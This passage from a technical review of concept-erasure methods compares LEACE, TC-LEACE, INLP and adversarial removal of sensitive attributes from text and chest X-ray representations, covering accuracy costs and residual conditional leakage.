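| | LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* | Obliviator, no occupation labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| | Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56 | about 61 |
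| | Conditional autoencoder | about 56 | about 74 |

The autoencoder beat Obliviator by 13 to 18 points, and it also did better on the other three language models. On the mention task, it only matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels. LEOPARD with 150 dimensions seems to beat Obliviator in the table, but this may only be because it was tested with a weaker probe.

The second network, d, can also take the opposite gender as input and produce a representation of the same biography as if it described a man instead of a woman, or the reverse. For BERT, a fixed gender probe classified more than 99% of these converted representations as the new gender. Researchers could use them to test whether a classifier relies on gender.

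### What a failed probe shows

Akbari and colleagues found that neural probes can miss gender information that is still in a representation. After they tried to remove gender in one step with a four-layer network, neural probes scored no better than chance, but a classifier with a Gaussian kernel still reached about 80%. When the second step of their method reduced the number of dimensions, the neural probes reached about 80% too. That step is calculated from the representation alone, so the representation must already have contained gender in a form the neural probes had failed to learn.

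They therefore report the highest accuracy from ten probes, three of them neural networks and seven with Gaussian kernels. This makes a false sense of security less likely, but the result applies only to those ten probes and the amount of data they were trained on.

The autoencoder paper tests for dependence between h′ and race without training a classifier. The researchers calculated HSIC between the two on new tweets, then shuffled the race labels 500 times to see how large HSIC would be by chance. They repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size. The table shows how many samples had a statistically significant dependence.

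| Tweets per sample | Mention task | Sentiment task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If race were completely gone, about one sample in 20 should give a positive result by chance, whatever the sample size. The rising counts show that some information about race remained on both tasks. It was much weaker than in the original BERT representations, which gave a positive result in every sample of every size. But even the best method of 2026 had not made the representations independent of race, and the test could not detect this with only 1,000 tweets per sample. A hospital that checks its representations on 1,000 patients could likewise miss a leak that a recipient with more data would find.

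## 2019 to 2026: what removal costs when attribute and task are associated

The nonlinear methods aim to make h statistically independent of gender. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that even if a method achieved this perfectly, every age classifier built on h would make at least a certain number of errors when age and gender are associated.

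### The minimum number of errors

If h is independent of gender, any classifier that uses only h labels the same share of men and women old. Call this share r. In the thousand faces, 80% of the men are old, so the error rate for men is at least |0.8 − r|, because labeling too many or too few men old produces at least that many mistakes. For women it is at least |r − 0.2|. Whatever r is, the two add up to at least 0.6. In general,

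(error rate for men) + (error rate for women) ≥ |beta|.

At least one group therefore has an error rate of |beta|/2 or more, which is 30% here. Since the thousand faces have equal numbers of men and women, no classifier could be more than 70% accurate on them, even if the original h contained everyone's exact age.

LEACE avoids this limit because it only makes the averages equal, so a last layer can still label different shares of men and women as old. Zhao and Gordon also show that if those shares differ by some gap, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least |beta| minus that gap.

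They tested adversarial training on records from the 1994 US census, predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women did, so |beta| is 0.197. The table gives percentages, except for the last column, which gives percentage points.

| Weight of the adversary | Overall error | Men's and women's error rates, added | Gap between men and women predicted to earn $50,000 |
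|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 |

With a weight of 5, the adversary closed most of the gap and raised the overall error by less than one point. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and hardly narrowed the gap further. The theorem didn't require any loss of accuracy here, because the ordinary classifier's error rates already added up to 27.5%, above the 19.7% minimum for a classifier with no gap. The bound matters most when a classifier would otherwise be very accurate.

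### The cost depends on the people tested

When age and gender are unrelated in a population, beta and the minimum are both zero. Removal can even raise accuracy in such a population, as it did on the extreme splits of actors' photographs.

The wrinkle classifier from the thousand-face example is 75% accurate however strong the association is. When half the people are old and half are men, the classifier that follows gender has an accuracy of (1 + beta)/2, which exceeds 75% only if beta is above 0.5. An engineer who expects beta to be below 0.5 among future users would do better with the wrinkle classifier, although it scores lower on a test set with the original skew.

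In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019), Dutta, Wei and colleagues proved that the same classifier can show a trade-off between fairness and accuracy on a biased dataset but none on an ideal population. They concluded that measuring accuracy on biased data is a mistake.

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, trained two classifiers to predict whether American defendants would reoffend. They constrained one to have similar error rates across groups defined by race and gender, and put hardly any such constraint on the other. The constrained classifier was slightly less accurate on test data with the original mix of people (66.0% compared with 66.8%), but more accurate when all the groups were equally represented (65.2% compared with 63.4%). The constraint was on predictions, and nothing was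 removed from a representation, but the same reasoning about test populations applies to removal.

Biased labels can have a similar effect. *ABCFair* (2024) compares fairness methods on a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels, training the models on the biased ones. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the biased labels but more accurate when tested on the unbiased labels. Methods that had looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

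Removing an attribute can reduce accuracy even when the data are balanced. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) showed that an attribute can help a model even if it adds no information beyond the real features. Suppose the task is to predict y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ from two real features, and the attribute is z = x₁ + αx₂. The only training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so it provides no information about how x₂ affects y.

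Without z, the smallest weights that fit this example are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With z, the model can fit it using smaller weights, 1 for x₁ and 1 for z. Because z contains αx₂, this gives x₂ an implicit weight of α. Removing z makes the model worse if α is close to 2, because the implicit weight is then nearly correct, but better if α is −2.

Khani and Liang proved that removal can increase error even when the task label y and the sensitive attribute z are unrelated in both the training and test data, and that it can help some groups while hurting others. Their theorem covers linear models with more features than training examples, so the effect should matter less when there is plenty of data.

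### When the gender probe relies on age

The minimum number of errors applies to any method that makes h independent of gender, but some methods also do avoidable damage. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found one cause in methods that use a trained probe to locate the attribute. If age and gender are associated, the probe may use signs of age to predict gender, and removing gender then destroys those signs too.

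This can happen even if h contains a perfect signal for gender. Many training procedures favor the probe with the widest margin, which is the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose the first number in h is age, 1 for old and −1 for young, and the second is positive for men and negative for women. The second number separates men from women less widely among people who fit the pattern. Old men are at (1, 0.5) and young women at (−1, −0.5), while old women are at (1, −2) and young men at (−1, 2).

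A probe that uses only the second number and one with weights (0.6, 0.8) both classify everyone correctly, but the first has a margin of 0.5 and the second a margin of 1, so training favors the second. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) would then remove the direction (0.6, 0.8), moving old men to (0.4, −0.3) and old women to (1.6, −1.2). Before the removal, an age classifier that used only the first number made no use of gender and gave both groups a score of 1. After it, the same classifier gives old women a score four times as high as old men.

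Kumar and colleagues proved that a maximum-margin probe will rely on task features whenever those features correctly separate the groups among the examples nearest the gender-only boundary. That condition is plausible for skewed data. Four-fifths of the thousand faces fit the pattern, so most of those nearest the boundary probably do too.

They tested INLP on classifiers that didn't use the attribute, which they ensured by training each one only on examples that shared one value of the attribute. They kept each classifier fixed during removal, and ideally its accuracy would not have changed. On artificial text, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, and fell sooner when the association was stronger. On the tweets used to predict sentiment or mentions, it ended below 60% whenever the task and attribute labels were associated.

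Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In the artificial test, when the two labels agreed in 80% of the examples, accuracy began to drop after seven rounds. By then, changing the attribute in the text shifted the classifier's predictions by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before removal.

Adversarial training has a similar weakness. Kumar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an encoder that keeps some gender information can have the same probe accuracy as one that keeps none and a wider margin on the task, so training will select the encoder that keeps some. In one experiment, adversarial training made a classifier use an attribute that it had not used before.

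The proofs assume a frozen representation with separate features for the task and the attribute. The paper predicts that any method based on probes will fail in similar ways. LEACE doesn't train a probe, but using it to remove gender also removes part of the age signal, because men and women differ in average age.

### What age itself reveals about gender

He and colleagues argued in November 2026 that some of this loss brings no useful privacy. Anyone who knows people's ages can guess gender correctly for 80% of the thousand faces without seeing h. They call this imputation. A hospital that lets a recipient predict a diagnosis has already accepted what the diagnosis reveals about the attribute. On their view, it only needs to remove conditional leakage, which is what h reveals about the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis.

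This argument suits privacy better than fairness. If past discrimination produced the labels, an employer may also want to break the link between gender and the predicted label.

The two kinds of leakage need separate measurements. With ties counted as half, someone who knows only the task label can reach an AUC of

1/2 + |beta|/2,

which is 0.8 for the thousand faces. If h reveals nothing more than age does, no probe can exceed this. A higher score is therefore evidence of conditional leakage, but a lower one doesn't rule it out.

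To look for conditional leakage directly, He and colleagues also give the probe the task label. They calculate its AUC separately for each label and average the results, giving more weight to labels with more man-woman pairs. This average is the conditional AUC, and a score of 0.5 means the probe detected no conditional leakage.

In the example where LEACE puts old men at (0.4, 0) and old women at (1.6, 0), a probe that is also given each person's age can identify everyone's gender, so the conditional AUC is 1.

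### Why h can't be guarded both ways

A proof by He and colleagues shows that no linear method can hide gender both overall and within each age group while still letting a linear classifier predict age.

Let s be any linear score calculated from h, with an average of s₁ for old people and s₀ for young people. If gender is guarded within each age group, these averages are the same for men and women. Since 80% of the men and 20% of the women are old,

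men's average = 0.8s₁ + 0.2s₀

women's average = 0.2s₁ + 0.8s₀.

The difference is 0.6(s₁ − s₀), or beta × (s₁ − s₀) in general. Guarding gender overall requires this difference to be zero. If beta is not zero, s₁ must equal s₀, so the score has the same average for old and young people and carries no linear signal about age.

The argument also works for complete independence if we replace the average score with the average of any function of the score. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a short proof that a score independent of the group, both overall and within each outcome class, has no predictive value when outcome rates differ between groups. The paper also calculates the best possible tradeoff for partial removal. The more the rates differ, the more fairness must be given up to keep the same predictive signal.

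Methods that aim for complete independence, such as Obliviator, therefore can't prevent conditional leakage if beta is not zero and h remains useful for the task. Independence doesn't prevent this leakage on balanced data either. For example, if h records only whether someone is either an old man or a young woman, it is independent of gender in a balanced set of faces, but it reveals the gender of anyone whose age is known.

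*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) starts from Zhao and Gordon's bound and proposes equal error rates as an alternative to demographic parity. He and colleagues applied a similar condition when removing a sensitive attribute from an already trained encoder.

### Removing gender within each age group

For the representation h = (a, g), where a and g are 1 or −1 for age and gender, the covariance with z is (0.3, 0.5). It has two parts:

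(0.3, 0.5) = (0, 0.32) + (0.3, 0.18).

The first part comes from differences between men and women of the same age, and the second from the men being older on average. LEACE removes the direction of the total, while He and colleagues' method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), removes only the direction of the first part.

TC-LEACE follows the same steps as LEACE, except that after whitening it finds the direction along which the data varies with gender separately for old people and young people, and removes both directions. In this example the two directions are the same, so the result is (a, 0.6a).

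| | Original h | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old men | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
| Old women | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
| Young men | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) | (−1, −0.6) |
| Young women | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) | (−1, −0.6) |

After TC-LEACE, men and women of the same age have identical representations. A probe can still predict gender with 80% accuracy, but only from age. The average squared change to h is also smaller in this example, at 0.64 compared with 1.36 for LEACE.

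Engineers need both age and gender labels to fit TC-LEACE, but they need neither to apply it to a new face. A closely related method in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) fits a separate LEACE projection for each task class and uses a predicted label to choose between them. It refits the projections every five epochs while the encoder trains.

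SPLINCE, which Holstege and colleagues designed to preserve the covariance with the task, doesn't resolve the conflict. It still prevents linear prediction of gender when the age groups are pooled, so preserving the linear signal for age must leave linear information about gender within at least one age group.

### Estimating the cost before removal

LEACE lowers accuracy because it shifts the scores of men and women in opposite directions. In the table, the scores of old men move closer to those of young women. Without noise, a classifier can still separate the two groups, but in real data their scores would start to overlap.

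He and colleagues derived a formula for the effect on a linear age score. It assumes that the scores have a normal distribution with the same spread in all four combinations of age and gender. Let A be the AUC for telling old from young people of the same gender, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If A is the same for men and women, then after LEACE,

AUC for old men against young women = Φ((1 − beta) × Φ⁻¹(A))

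AUC for old women against young men = Φ((1 + beta) × Φ⁻¹(A)).

With beta = 0.6 and A = 0.90, this gives the following results for the thousand faces. The "before" column assumes a score that doesn't use gender.

| Old person and young person compared | Share of pairs | AUC before | AUC after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man and woman | 64% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Same gender | 32% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Woman and man | 4% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
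| All pairs | 100% | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Old women become easier to distinguish from young men, but there are few such pairs. The overall AUC falls to 0.77, even though ranking within each gender is as good as before. TC-LEACE doesn't force this shift, because it allows men's average score to be higher when more of them are old.

### Chest tubes in X-rays

He and colleagues tested the methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so beta was about 0.77. The diagnosis alone could predict a tube with an AUC of 0.886.

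They used frozen representations from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, and tested on patients whose images they had not used to fit the removal. For the attacks on the chest tube, they used the better of a logistic regression and a small neural network, except in the last row. All figures are AUCs.

| | No removal | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
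| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, the representations still revealed which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube. The conditional AUC was 0.771, well above the 0.578 that He and colleagues set as the limit for noise. Two common checks did not detect this. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as it always does. On new patients, the attack scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone, so a hospital might conclude that the representations revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis.

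LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUC for a collapsed lung by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042. About 73% of the drop in AUC under LEACE came from comparisons between patients with and without a tube. Before removal, collapsed lungs were easier to detect in patients with a tube, probably because the classifier used the tube as a clue. After LEACE, they were harder to detect in those patients than in patients without a tube.

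Some of TC-LEACE's advantage could come from keeping that clue. However, it also did better than LEACE when no patient had a tube (AUC 0.854 versus 0.808), so it preserved more real signs of a collapsed lung.

TC-LEACE improved on LEACE in accuracy but not in privacy. Its conditional AUC was practically the same as LEACE's, and the logistic regression did slightly better against it. The main difficulty was a shortage of data. Only 170 X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and each fit had about 100 of them from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted the methods on the same representations that they released, the logistic regression fell to about chance after TC-LEACE but still beat chance after LEACE. The guarantee therefore held on those data but carried over poorly to new patients.

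The choice of method also mattered less for recipients who used a neural network to detect collapsed lungs. They lost only 0.021 with LEACE and 0.015 with TC-LEACE. LEACE had hidden much of the information about the diagnosis from linear classifiers without destroying it.

### Subtracting group averages can make leakage worse

Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, proposed removing age, sex and race from chest X-ray representations by subtracting whatever a linear regression can predict from a patient's recorded attributes, as the "oracle" version of LEACE does. With one of their encoders, this lowered a linear probe's AUC for sex from 0.979 to 0.507 and the average AUC for diagnoses by about 1.4%.

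Removal that uses each new patient's recorded attributes can add those attributes to the representation. Suppose h contains only a, the person's age, coded as 1 for old and −1 for young, and no other information about gender. Among the thousand faces, the average of a is 0.6 for men and −0.6 for women. Subtracting these averages gives 0.4 for old men, 1.6 for old women, −1.6 for young men and −0.4 for young women. The averages for men and women are now equal, but each of the four groups has a different value, so anyone can read a person's gender from the new h, which was calculated using the gender records.

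Ordinary LEACE can't add information in this way because it calculates the new representation from h alone. In this extreme example, it would have to delete the only number.

He and colleagues found the same problem in the X-rays. They subtracted the averages for patients with and without a chest tube, then trained neural networks to detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The conditional AUC rose for all three encoders:

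| Encoder | Original representations | After orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

This doesn't contradict the earlier results for sex. Weber and colleagues tested linear probes on all patients together, so they could not detect leakage of this kind. The attribute here was also chest tubes, which have an unusually strong association with collapsed lungs.

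### Results for 85 pairs of attributes

He and colleagues also ran the experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, because one medical example can't show how the effects change with beta. They used four general-purpose image encoders. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and used one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute. Of these, 85 pairs had enough images, with |beta| between 0 and 0.684.

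LEACE removed little of the conditional leakage. The conditional AUC was still between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the encoder, and 91% to 97% of the original advantage over guessing remained. Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear. With the CLIP encoder, for instance, a logistic regression reached an AUC of only 0.579.

The formula predicted LEACE's loss on comparisons between groups with an average error of about 0.003, using only measurements made before removal, and it explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs. Engineers could therefore estimate the loss for a linear classifier before deciding whether to use LEACE. On the X-rays, the formula predicted 0.146 for this part of the loss, higher than the actual 0.128, because LEACE only partly equalized the averages of new patients.

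He and colleagues had predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce this loss on average over all the pairs, but the results did not meet the significance limit of 0.05 that they had set. The loss fell for every encoder, from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, with p-values between 0.056 and 0.109 after a correction for testing twelve hypotheses.

The results varied with the strength of the association. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE removed about two-thirds of the loss. In the middle third it made almost no difference, and in the weakest third it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. TC-LEACE seems worthwhile mainly when the association is strong, but this comparison was descriptive and did not replace the failed test.

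The evidence from a realistic application also comes from only one hospital and one pair of labels, and the team had explored those X-rays before fixing its hypotheses. Both labels were binary throughout. TC-LEACE doesn't protect against nonlinear probes, and He and colleagues did not develop a nonlinear version. Where such probes are a concern, they recommend using a nonlinear method that removes the attribute within each task class, or restricting who can obtain and use the representations.
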